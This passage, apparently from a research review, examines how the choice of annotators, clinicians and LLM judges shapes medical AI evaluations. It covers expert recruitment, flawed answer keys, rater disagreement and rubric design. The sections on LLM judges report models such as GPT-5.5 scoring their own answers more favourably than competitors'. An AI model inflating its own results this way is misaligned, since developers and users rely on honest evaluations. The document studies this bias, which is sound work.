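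Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, a summary of the same research, explains that most survey respondents accepted that diversity affects the quality of a dataset, but few recruited on that basis. Many teams chose annotators by language or location and rarely considered what they knew from experience. Their reasons fell into several groups:

- Some believed that their tasks had definite answers, so an annotator's background should make no difference. They thought diversity especially unimportant if a task required subject expertise.
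- Many hired through outside platforms and knew little about the people who did the work. Privacy concerns and legal limits made it hard to find out more.
- Deadlines and budgets favoured larger datasets and better-performing models. Teams working on new applications wanted a working product first.
- Those who did try to recruit a varied pool had trouble deciding which social categories mattered and justifying the cost.

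Kapania and colleagues trace these choices to a belief that data can represent the world neutrally, which leads teams to treat annotators' perspectives as bias. That belief may be part of the explanation, but a team with a fixed budget and a factual question can have good reason not to recruit by demographic group, since demographics usually explain little of the variation in labels.

The belief that expert tasks don't need diversity is harder to defend, because a team that hired only one of the three psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers would not have found out that they disagreed.

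The survey is too small to show how common each obstacle is in the industry, but it is better evidence that the obstacles exist, and other interviews support this. One dataset curator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) had difficulty recruiting medical experts to label radiology data, even when offering $75 or $100 an hour. Another wanted annotators with varied backgrounds and beliefs, but said that some personal attributes "might even be illegal to ask about" in particular countries. Experts may therefore be hard to recruit even when a project can pay well, and a project that wants a varied pool may be unable to check whether it has one. Health history is also sensitive, so a team looking for people who have taken antidepressants could face both problems.

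### Are annotators interchangeable?

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from seven conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. It argues that projects treat annotators as interchangeable and choose them for speed, past accuracy and agreement with others. Such projects favour formal qualifications over lived experience, or use broad demographic labels as a substitute for it. *label from Somewhere* (2026), a paper from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, likewise argues that treating annotators as interchangeable hides how their social position affects their labels.

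Munir and colleagues want projects to match annotators to material by relevant experience rather than demographic category. This fits the evidence that a person's group is a poor guide to their individual judgement. In one of their best examples, academic and clinical experts often overestimated how much people with intellectual disabilities would understand of texts simplified for them. This is more than a difference of opinion between two groups, because researchers can test whether a reader has understood a text.

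Munir and colleagues give a less conclusive account of the Chicago research on tweets. They report that students labelled fewer posts as aggressive than community members did, and describe this as students underestimating aggression. They also say that community members flagged more posts because they wanted to protect their communities. Someone with that aim may sensibly flag a post that is probably harmless, so the higher count doesn't prove that community members understood the posts better. A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking annotators what the writer meant and, in a second question, whether somebody should follow up.

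The review also cites a finding that volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowd workers on specialised material. Munir and colleagues credit the volunteers' motivation in one passage and their lived experience in another. A comparison between volunteers with relevant experience and paid workers without it can't separate the effects of motivation and experience. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the ratio implies that the paid workers were right at most 53% of the time. Part of the gap could therefore come from unusually poor crowd work, like that in the 2023 repeat of *CODA-19*.

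More than half of the 346 papers come from two conferences on how people interact with computers, and the review excludes journals, where much medical annotation research appears. It gives no count of how many papers defined expertise or recruited for lived experience, so its claim that projects rarely do either is a judgement by well-informed readers rather than a measured rate.

Munir and colleagues add that pay can produce agreement. Annotators in some of the studies they reviewed said that clients disliked subjective answers and that they might not be paid if they departed from the instructions. These annotators have good reason to guess what the client wants, so their labels may agree closely whatever they think themselves.

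### Rating Gemini outside one's expertise

In December 2024, news outlets reported that contractors rating answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, had been told to work on prompts even when they lacked the relevant knowledge. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, they had been free to skip prompts far outside their expertise, such as a specialised question about cardiology. GlobalLogic then announced that Google had changed the guidelines, which now read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", as Android Authority quotes the guidelines, and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

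Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that contractors checking the answers could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that accuracy could fall because difficult prompts would no longer go to people with more expertise. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

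All these reports rely on internal documents seen by one outlet, TechCrunch, so they don't independently confirm one another. They are good evidence of the instructions contractors received, but not of how often contractors rated medical answers they didn't understand, or whether Gemini got worse as a result.

Google's reply also leaves open the possibility that ratings affect a model indirectly, for example if managers use them to choose between two versions. Suppose one version answers questions about heart drugs clearly but gets some doses wrong, while the other gives correct doses in awkward prose. Raters without medical training would probably prefer the first version.

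The new rule could still work in a well-designed project. Lay raters can judge whether an answer about cardiology is clear, and their notes would show which answers need a cardiologist. Google would have both lay and expert judgements if it sent those answers to a cardiologist, but the notes would serve no purpose if it averaged the ratings with all the others.

### Three Chinese doctors who left AI work

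Annotators with medical training can also find that the job prevents them from using it. Yicai's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (roughly, "The doctors training AI models can't keep going", August 2026) presents interviews with three people who had left such work, using pseudonyms and not naming their employers. The interviews can show how a project's rules may change its labels in ways an outsider might not think to look for, but they can't show how common the complaints are, because there are only three and people who quit are more likely to have complaints than those who stayed.

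One of the three spent three years extracting diagnoses, drugs, operations and outcomes from hospital records. A new patient needed 10 to 20 labels and took two or three minutes, while someone with a long illness could need more than 60 labels and take 20 minutes. The daily target rose in steps from 150 patients to 280, and by the end even 300 a day did not earn full performance pay. At two to three minutes each, 300 patients would take 10 to 15 hours even if all of them were new, so nobody could have reached that number while reading long records carefully.

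This labeller had studied at a medical college for three years and worked at a rural health centre for one, but was still planning to take the physician's licensing exam. A paper on the project could truthfully have referred to "medically trained annotators", and many readers would have imagined practising doctors.

Another interviewee, who had a master's degree in neurosurgery, spent two months scoring conversations between users and a technology company's health chatbot. Two people scored each conversation for qualities such as accuracy, wording and handling of risk, then discussed their differences, and a team leader reviewed the result. The interviewee liked this process and saw the chatbot improve within weeks, so the feedback was evidently of some use.

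But the team also had an unwritten rule against giving full marks too often. The team leader sent work back if reviewers broke the rule, so they looked for faults in answers they considered excellent. The interviewee said this made the chatbot seem to keep improving without ever becoming good enough.

A rule like that can hide progress. Suppose the share of answers that deserve full marks rises from 40% to 80%, but reviewers feel safe giving full marks to only 30%. The recorded share stays at 30%. The company might also train its chatbot to correct faults that reviewers invented.

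The third interviewee was a dermatologist with more than 20 years' experience who worked part-time on a skin-disease chatbot. Doctors on the project named possible diseases from a photograph, with no other information about the patient. At first they had no common standard, and their answers ranged from a few words to detailed diagnoses. Some used the latest official disease names, while others used everyday ones. Reconciling the answers took so long that two or three hours of work often earned one hour's pay, and the dermatologist left after two weeks.

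The company later reorganised the project and invited the dermatologist back. It now trained its doctors to take a common approach, which made the work more efficient, but a manager told them not to diagnose diseases with a very low incidence. The dermatologist suspected this was because rare diagnoses caused disagreements that took time to resolve. The rule may be justified, since a doctor who names a rare disease from a single photograph will usually be wrong. But with so little information, the dermatologist would normally list every reasonable possibility, including rare ones. The dermatologist turned down further work.

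The damage would hardly lower overall accuracy. If one photograph in 200 shows a rare disease, a model that never suggests one loses only half a percentage point but misses every patient who has one. If the test labels come from doctors following the same rule, that model loses nothing, and a model that correctly identifies a rare disease is marked wrong.

The chatbot and skin-disease projects could both have done well in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit. A paper about the skin-disease project could have reported experienced specialists, training and a procedure for resolving differences. A paper about the chatbot project could have reported two medically trained reviewers per conversation, discussion of every disagreement and a final check by a team leader. These details would not have revealed the rule that distorted the labels in either project. Even publishing the guidelines wouldn't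 have exposed the ban on frequent full marks, because nobody had written it down.

A company that buys labels from such a project could test for both rules without relying on former employees. It could slip in answers that an outside panel considers faultless and count how many receive full marks. It could also include photographs of rare skin diseases confirmed by biopsy and check whether any doctor names them.

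## What happens to scores and rankings when the raters change

Changing the raters can affect a test's results in three ways. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 patients' questions, and a panel of pharmacists accepts 80 of chatbot A's answers and 70 of chatbot B's. A stricter panel might accept 60 and 50, which changes both scores but not the ranking. A panel with other priorities might accept 60 and 65, which reverses the ranking. Or a new panel might disagree with the pharmacists on just a few borderline answers, which could change the ranking only if the chatbots' scores were close. To find out which of these happens, researchers have to keep the answers fixed and change only the raters.

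### Translators and crowd workers

Machine translation provides an early large test. In 2019, some systems appeared to match or beat human translators at WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that crowd workers supplied about two-thirds of the ratings, and cites evidence that crowd workers accept subtle errors more readily than professional translators do.

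In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings of translations from the 2020 competition. For each of two language pairs, they chose ten translations of the same news texts, some by machines and some by people. Crowd workers and a group of six professional translators rated them on the same scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), with one crowd rating and three professional ratings per segment. Six other professionals marked individual errors instead, with 5 penalty points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones.

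These are six of the ten translations from Chinese into English, with ranks in brackets.

| Translation | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Rank by marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 1 |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 3 |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 7 |
| DeepMind | 5.07 (3) | 3.97 (8) | 8 |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 10 |

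The professionals gave every translation a lower score than the crowd did. They ranked the two human translations highest and put the translation the crowd ranked first in seventh place. The two groups of professionals had no members in common and used different methods, but they ranked all ten translations in the same order, apart from one tie.

The crowd mostly failed to tell good translations from slightly flawed ones, though, and did not really prefer the machines. Eight of its ten scores lie between 4.99 and 5.11. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error for the difference between two translations would be about 0.06, so THUNLP's lead of 0.02 over Human A is not meaningful.

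The crowd and the professionals ranked the ten English-to-German translations almost identically (rank correlation 0.94), whereas the other ranking changed considerably with the raters. The professionals' scores varied much more, from 3.32 to 5.16, compared with 4.85 to 5.31 for the crowd. The main disagreement was over a human translation that linguists had deliberately paraphrased. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked two machine translations above it, perhaps because literal translations are easier to check.

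Freitag and colleagues put more emphasis on how their professionals' rankings differed from the competition's official ones. That comparison isolates the effect of the raters less well. The official raters for German were researchers and translators rather than crowd workers. For Chinese, crowd workers compared each translation with a human translation instead of the original text, so both the raters and the task differed.

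### Three doctors and 50 answers

A safe chatbot should notice when a patient leaves out something important. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four language models reply. A reply counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, rather than confidently giving advice as if nothing were missing.

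Three doctors rated the same 50 of the 200 answers without knowing which model had written them. The two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70% of the answers, and Afrasyab, the third doctor, accepted 54%. If a company had hired only one of the independent clinicians, its reported safety score could therefore have differed by 18 points depending on which one it hired.

The two clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 answers. Their totals imply that the more lenient one accepted 11 answers that the stricter one rejected, and that the reverse happened only twice. If they had applied the same standard and differed only by chance, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. (The true figure is somewhat higher because some of the 50 answers responded to the same shortened message.)

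Most of the gap came from contested answers. Afrasyab also had four LLM judges rate the answers, and the clinicians' totals can be split by how the judges voted.

| LLM judges' votes | Answers | Stricter clinician accepted | More lenient clinician accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four accepted | 31 | 23 | 26 |
| Judges split | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| All four rejected | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The clinicians' totals differ by nine answers, and the 13 answers on which the judges disagreed account for six of those nine. Changing the clinician had no effect on the answers that every judge rejected.

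The deletions were often clumsy. Of the 33 distinct messages behind the sample, 24 stopped in the middle of a word and 14 could still be answered safely. Seven were requests such as rewriting a text, not clinical questions. These flaws don't explain the clinicians' disagreement, because the gap was slightly larger, at 22 points, on the 28 answers to clinical questions that Afrasyab judged to be truly missing something important. The sample is too small, at about a dozen answers per model, to show whether the two clinicians would have ranked the models differently.

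### When the answer key is wrong

Multiple-choice exams have this problem too, even when a computer marks them, because somebody wrote the answer key and a clinician who checks it may disagree. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) quotes a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. Medical students caught the mistake in the answer key, which gave the glossopharyngeal nerve, although the trigeminal nerve controls the chewing muscles.

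Researchers have found many such faults:

- Google's researchers had US primary care physicians relabel the test questions in MedQA, a widely used set modelled on the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) explains that they were looking for wrong answers, missing figures and questions with more than one defensible answer.
- A practising physician who reviewed samples from MedQA and three other tests for *Medmarks* (2026) found questions that nobody could answer as written. In one, the four options were just the letters A, B, C and D.
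- In MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, an automated audit flagged 279 of 1,047 reference answers (26.6%) as probably wrong, according to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025). The flagged items are suspects rather than confirmed errors.

Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve, because they cause a larger share of the recorded errors. Suppose 30 of a test's 1,000 keys are wrong, and a model answers those 30 questions correctly but is marked wrong on all of them. If it answers 90% of the other 970 correctly, it makes 97 real mistakes, and the wrong keys cause about a quarter of its recorded errors. If it answers 98% correctly, it makes about 19 real mistakes, and the wrong keys cause 61% of its recorded errors.

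Studying a model's errors can make a test look worse than it is. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) selected 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. Individual clinicians agreed with the key on only 51% to 59% of them. Selecting questions that a model failed picks up both faulty questions and very hard ones, so this doesn't mean that almost half of MedQA's keys are wrong.

Correcting the key may change scores without changing ranks. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. In one, every model chose to assess the patient and summon help, but the keyed answer was to check the pulse. No clinician has reviewed the 107, so some may be difficult rather than faulty. Removing them would raise every model's score but couldn't change the ranking, since each model would lose the same number of errors. A faulty question can affect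 the ranking only if some models match the key and others don't. In that case, a model that has memorised the published answers may gain an advantage.

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers wrong, and a medical oncologist rechecked those 78. Fifteen were correct, which raises accuracy from 95.3% to 96.2%. Another 15 had errors too minor to matter clinically, and accepting those too would raise it to 97.1%. The oncologist checked only answers marked wrong, so the review could only raise the score.

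The other review, in *ClinicalBench* (2026), covered 120 questions about hospital records. An emergency physician found that software had produced many wrong reference answers, for example by confusing drugs ordered in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge. All the reference answers about changes in treatment were wrong. Wrong reference answers caused 63% of the automatic grader's rejections of correct answers.

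### Do LLM judges rank systems as specialists do?

Physicians are expensive, so many projects have an LLM judge rate the answers instead. HealthBench reported a close match between its judge and physicians, and later studies have examined whether this holds for other material and whether judges at least choose the same winner as physicians.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool, against three general-purpose models. The questions came from physicians who had used OpenEvidence at work. In the full study, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs, shown as plain text.

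Feng and colleagues scored each system by its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. On accuracy, the specialists gave OpenEvidence +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. They also ranked OpenEvidence first on clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

The LLM judges generally agreed on the best system but not on the order of the others. Feng and colleagues measured agreement using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Averaged over the five qualities, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges gave −0.067.

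A judge that ranks OpenEvidence first among the four systems can't have a tau below 0, because even if it reverses the order of the other three, it gets three of the six pairs right. GPT-5.5 and the combined panel both averaged below 0, so each must have put another system above OpenEvidence on at least one quality, which means that even the agreement about the winner was incomplete.

Some of the disagreement over the other ranks is harmless. The specialists' accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini differ by 0.6 points, and each has a margin of error of nearly 8, so their order is close to random. The specialists also agreed only modestly with one another, with kappas between 0.23 and 0.38 on four qualities and 0.09 on ease of checking. But they clearly placed GPT-5.5 last, so a judge that moved it up the ranking contradicted a well-supported result.

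The human ranking also has a weakness, because OpenEvidence supplied the questions and emailed the surveys, and 52% of the raters had accounts with it. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

### When a model judges itself

Afrasyab's study shows how a judge can change the ranking of models it competes against. The table gives the share of each model's 50 answers that each judge accepted as appropriate.

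| Model | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude as judge | Grok as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

Claude ranked first under every judge. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it was the judge, tied for second under Claude, third under Grok and last under Gemini. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards all the models. After adjustment for that leniency, it still scored its own answers about 11 points too high, though the confidence interval for this bias includes zero. Across all four judges, the tendency to favour their own company's model was statistically significant (p = 0.04), which is the lowest p-value the test could produce because there are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four models.

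Using several judges can reduce the effect of changing any one of them. Afrasyab found that dropping any one judge from a panel of four left the ranking unchanged.

Adding judges still did not make them as strict as the stricter clinician. The four judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the 50 answers that the clinicians rated. All were significantly more lenient than the clinician who accepted 52%, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the one who accepted 70%. Whether LLM judges are too lenient therefore depends partly on which clinician sets the standard.

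### Finding what an answer leaves out

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because nothing in the answer looks wrong. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges could identify medical answers that left out important information. They used three models as judges and several scoring methods, from a three-point scale to a checklist written for each question.

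The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. The AUC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so guessing gives 0.5. Even if clinicians had used the judges' scores to choose which answers to read, they would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case about pregnancy, the clinician found that the answer lacked a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge found that it lacked warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Comparing only the verdicts would count this as agreement. Both omissions may be real, and a developer who fixed only the one the judge found would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed.

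The results on HealthBench conversations are less reliable than they look, because GPT-4.1, not clinicians, checked the answers against criteria that physicians had written. An answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of its criteria, and by that standard 77% of HealthBench's "ideal" answers were incomplete. On the other dataset, MedExpert, clinicians identified the omissions themselves, and the best AUC was only 0.56. But two of the three judges were open models with 70 billion parameters and the third was GPT-5 Mini, so stronger models might do better.

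### Rwandan clinicians and five judges

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with six doctors at a district hospital in Rwanda as raters of answers to community health workers' questions. Language models and local clinicians had written the answers. Two doctors separately rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. They then discussed any scores that differed by more than a point.

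The doctors' ratings came from an earlier study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, which describes the doctors as senior. Williams and colleagues add that all six were general practitioners and that four had three years' clinical experience. The hospital and Rwanda's health authorities chose them to represent frontline care, and specialists might have been less suitable for that purpose.

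A judge counted as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was, with 95% probability, within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent (of 11) | General tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 criteria |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 criteria |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |

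The test compares average scores, so it doesn't show that a judge agreed with the doctors on individual answers. Average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors, and 0.53 between two judges. The judges agreed more with each other than with any doctor, and without the doctors' ratings, the agreement among judges could easily be mistaken for reliability.

Combining the judges helped only a little. The best weighted combination was equivalent on five criteria, and that result is optimistic because the researchers chose the weights to fit the same doctors' scores. An unweighted average of all five judges was equivalent on only one criterion.

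No judge or combination of judges was equivalent to the local doctors in rating demographic bias. The judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding it, whereas the doctors saw bias in some. As with EquityMedQA, there is no independent key to show whether the doctors were right in each case. But a judge that gives nearly every answer the same score can't identify the biased ones.

Language also affected the judges' scores. In Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, MedGemma became more lenient relative to the doctors and GPT-5 became harsher, while GPT-OSS's scores moved closer to the doctors' scores. The doctors favoured answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured answers from its own family of models, though some of that preference may reflect better answers rather than prejudice.

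Cost is the main argument for using the judges anyway. A doctor's rating cost $9.17 per answer, about 75 times as much as a rating from the most expensive judge.

### Where judges and clinicians agree

Other studies have found much closer agreement. At Amazon, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built *PatientAgentBench*, a test of health assistants that can book appointments and order prescriptions. They compared two LLM judges with eight licensed clinicians on 75 conversations. On a five-point scale, the judges' average was within one point of the clinicians' average 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the quality rated. That was about as good as the clinicians' agreement with one another, or better.

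Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement is a generous standard. If 80% of the clinicians' scores were 3 or higher, a judge that gave every conversation a 4 would reach 80% agreement. The researchers made this less likely by including very good and very bad conversations. They also trained the clinicians in three practice rounds, comparing their scores with the judges' after each one, and later refined the rubrics where they disagreed. High agreement after this process shows that judges and clinicians can learn to apply the same rubric. It is weaker evidence that other clinicians would have given those scores without the training.

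The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also finished first and second among the ten models in the test, with 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. Claude Sonnet 5 was third with 4.20. Gaps this small could easily come from judges favouring their own answers. That bias is unlikely to explain the much lower score of the weakest model, 3.10.

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports even better results for patients' questions about surgery. When sorting answers into four categories, its judge and physicians agreed on 93.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. The narrow subject and clearly defined categories probably helped. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that HealthBench's judge did well because it answered yes or no to specific criteria, whereas their own judge had to give broad ratings from 1 to 5.

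A judge that substitutes well for raters on one criterion may not do so on another. For example, it may be good at checking whether an answer mentions a drug's maximum dose but poor at deciding whether the answer suits a rural clinic.

### Tuning a judge to one panel

One way to improve a judge is to adjust it until it reproduces a panel's ratings. For *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had six physicians rate AI-written second opinions on 110 difficult cases. An automated search then tried short instructions for the judge and favoured those that brought its scores closest to the physicians'. The search used 80 of the cases, leaving the other 30 to check the result. The tuned judge later scored 3,040 reports on 190 new cases.

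This procedure fits the judge to the panel's standards, including unstated ones. If the six physicians cared little about warnings on drug interactions, the search would favour instructions that didn't penalise missing warnings. The judge would then overlook missing warnings in all 3,040 reports, and a developer training a model to score well would have no reason to make it include them. The 30 reserved cases couldn't reveal the problem because the same physicians had rated them.

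Tuning may also hide disagreement within the panel. Bokov and colleagues minimised the average absolute difference between the judge's scores and the physicians', which pulls the judge towards the median rating. Suppose three physicians rate a report's safety from 0 to 3. Two give it a 3, but the third sees a dangerous interaction and gives it a 0. A judge that answers 3 is off by a total of three points, while one that answers 2 is off by four. Tuning therefore favours the 3, which doesn't reflect the third physician's warning.

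The psychiatrists' disagreement about disclaimers shows how much the choice of panel could matter. A judge tuned to psychiatrist A would often give a reply 4 for boundaries where one tuned to psychiatrist C would give it 2, even if each matched its own psychiatrist very well. Running either judge on thousands more replies would make its average score more precise, but that average would still reflect one psychiatrist's standard.

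### Can prompted personas replace a varied pool?

A project that can't afford a demographically varied pool might instead ask a language model to answer as a series of personas, such as a 70-year-old retired nurse and a 22-year-old student. Personas could replace that pool only if the model's answers varied across them the way real people's answers do.

Hu and Collier found that describing annotators to language models did little, on average, to improve predictions of the annotators' ratings, though newer models may do better. Bokov and colleagues assigned medical specialties to their models, but they cite research showing that a role label alone does not guarantee better performance and can make answers depend on irrelevant details of the persona.

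Personas might also exaggerate the differences between groups. For example, 16 of 23 Black raters and 9 of 25 White raters called the chatbot conversation about a "lynching tree" unsafe. If a model simulated the same number of raters from each group, and answered "unsafe" for every Black persona and for no White persona, 48% of the personas would call the conversation unsafe, close to the real 52%. The overall score would look accurate, but the gap between the groups would be 100 points instead of 34, and no persona would reflect the views of the seven Black raters and nine White raters who disagreed with most of their group.

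Asking the same model for more answers doesn't add the experience of more people. If the model has little information about how Rwandan patients describe pain, prompting it to answer as a thousand Rwandan personas won't add any.

A fair test would collect ratings from real people in each group and compare them with the personas' ratings of the same answers. It would compare the spread of ratings within each group as well as the average, and include the same model without a persona to show whether the descriptions helped. If the personas passed, a project might need fewer human annotators for similar material. But the test requires a varied pool of real annotators, and the project would have to repeat it whenever the model, the population or the kind of question changed.

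## How to choose annotators for a given task

It is better to list the questions the annotators will answer before working out whom the project can afford to hire, because some questions about a text require a pharmacist and others require the people who will read it. Many projects start with the hiring budget instead.

### Nine steps

1. Split the task into separate questions. "Is this a good answer?" mixes accuracy with tone, so two raters may give different scores without disagreeing about either. The psychiatrists who argued over disclaimers would probably have agreed on whether a reply contained one.
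2. Decide whether each question has a fact to recover or asks for a judgement. It helps to ask whether new evidence could show that every annotator was wrong. It could if they had all approved a dose that was too high, but not if they had all found a sentence patronising.
3. Name the knowledge that a factual question needs, or the target population for a judgement. "Pharmacists who practise in Kenya" is more useful than "experts", and "people who have taken a blood thinner in the past two years" is more useful than "patients".
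4. Test candidates for factual questions on sample items, because credentials don't show whether someone can do this particular task. Someone other than the candidates should settle the answers first. Fifty items are enough to reject a weak candidate but not to rank good ones, since a person who gets 80% of them right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 89%. For judgements, test only whether people are paying attention.
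5. Recruit for spread within the qualified group, on whatever might change the answers. For clinicians that could be country of practice or school of thought, and for patients it could be age or reading ability. This makes the annotators less likely to share the same errors.
6. Set the number of labels per item after a pilot round. If pilot annotators nearly always agree, extra labels add little. A project that has to act on each item needs more labels per item than one that only reports an average.
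7. Keep every individual label, with a code for the person who gave it. Nobody can reweight a stored majority vote or check it for a split between groups.
8. Fix the rule for combining labels before any arrive, including what happens to ties. Managers who choose the rule afterwards may pick the one that favours their own model, even without meaning to.
9. Report each panel's results separately.

Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *GENDIS*, a study of how comments on popular YouTube channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria refer to gender. They asked annotators first whether a comment referred to gender at all, and then whether it treated gender negatively, positively or neutrally. Asking only whether a comment was sexist would have put praise for women in the same category as remarks about football. Three annotators from each country's panel independently labelled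 each of that country's 3,200 comments, and a label needed two of the three votes. The annotators used guidelines that the researchers had revised after a pilot.

Because the researchers kept the individual labels and reported each country separately, they could see where annotators disagreed. In Nigeria, 306 of the 1,623 comments about gender (19%) had no majority on the second question, compared with 14 of 1,470 in India (1%). Phrases such as "man must hustle" can be read as a description or as a rule about how men should behave. But three annotators per country are too few to show whether Nigerian comments are more ambiguous or these three people happened to read them differently. A second Nigerian panel could label a few hundred of the same comments to find out.

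### Three hundred answers about medicines

Suppose a company wants to check 300 of its chatbot's answers about medicines. Clinicians judge whether each answer is accurate and whether following it could cause harm. Patients who take the medicines judge whether each answer is clear and respectful.

| Panel | Ratings | Minutes per rating | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clinicians per answer | 900 | 5 | 75 | $9,000 at $120 an hour |
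| Ten patients per answer | 3,000 | 2 | 100 | $2,500 at $25 an hour |

The company hires 15 clinicians, who rate 60 answers each, and 100 patients, who rate 30 each. Halving the clinicians' hours would save $4,500, and halving the patients' hours would save $1,250.

Suppose 30 of the 300 answers are harmful, and each clinician notices 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly objects to 5% of the safe ones. If the company halves the clinicians' hours but still has every answer reviewed, half the answers get one reviewer and half get two.

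| Clinicians and rule | Harmful answers missed (of 30) | Safe answers flagged (of 270) |
|---|---|---|
| Three, flag if any one objects | 0.2 | 39 |
| Three, flag if at least two object | 3.1 | 2 |
| One or two, flag if any one objects | 3.6 | 20 |

With three clinicians, a company that takes a majority vote misses nearly as many harmful answers as one that pays for half the hours but acts on every objection. If the company acts on every objection from the three clinicians, it sends about 68 answers to another clinician for a final decision. This adds about six hours, but that seems worthwhile to catch three more harmful answers than a majority vote would. These figures assume that clinicians miss harmful answers independently of one another.

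The company could instead keep three clinicians per answer and check only 150 answers. If it only wants to estimate how often the chatbot gives harmful advice, it loses little precision, since the margin of error around an estimate of 10% grows from 3.4 to 4.8 percentage points. But if it plans to publish all 300 answers on its website, about 15 harmful ones will go out unchecked at that rate.

Halving the patients' hours cuts the ratings per answer from ten to five. Suppose the company rewrites any answer that fewer than 60% of its patient raters find clear. An answer that only 40% of all patients would find clear then has a 17% chance of passing with ten raters and a 32% chance with five.

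If the company halves the number of ratings, it can estimate the chatbot's average clarity more precisely by giving each patient fewer answers than by hiring fewer patients. Suppose patients find 70% of the answers clear overall, and two ratings by the same patient have a correlation of 0.1 because some people are easier to satisfy than others. With 100 patients rating 30 answers each, the margin of error is 3.2 percentage points. It rises to 4.6 with 50 patients rating 30 answers each, but only to 3.6 with 100 patients rating 15 each. Keeping all 100 patients also keeps twice as many older patients in the panel, although recruiting 100 people costs more than recruiting 50.

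### When the panels conflict

The two panels answer different questions, so most conflicts between them are easy to resolve. If the clinicians approve an answer but the patients can't follow it, the company should rewrite it and have a clinician check the new wording. If the patients like an answer that the clinicians consider harmful, the company should correct it urgently. Averaging the panels' scores would hide both problems, because an answer with 1 out of 5 for safety and 5 out of 5 for clarity would get a 3, the same as an answer with 3 for each.

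Sometimes fixing one panel's complaint lowers the other panel's rating. Suppose the chatbot tells someone on warfarin, a blood thinner, "Do not take ibuprofen. You could bleed to death." The clinicians approve, but seven of ten patients find it disrespectful. They prefer "It's usually best to avoid ibuprofen", which the clinicians consider too weak.

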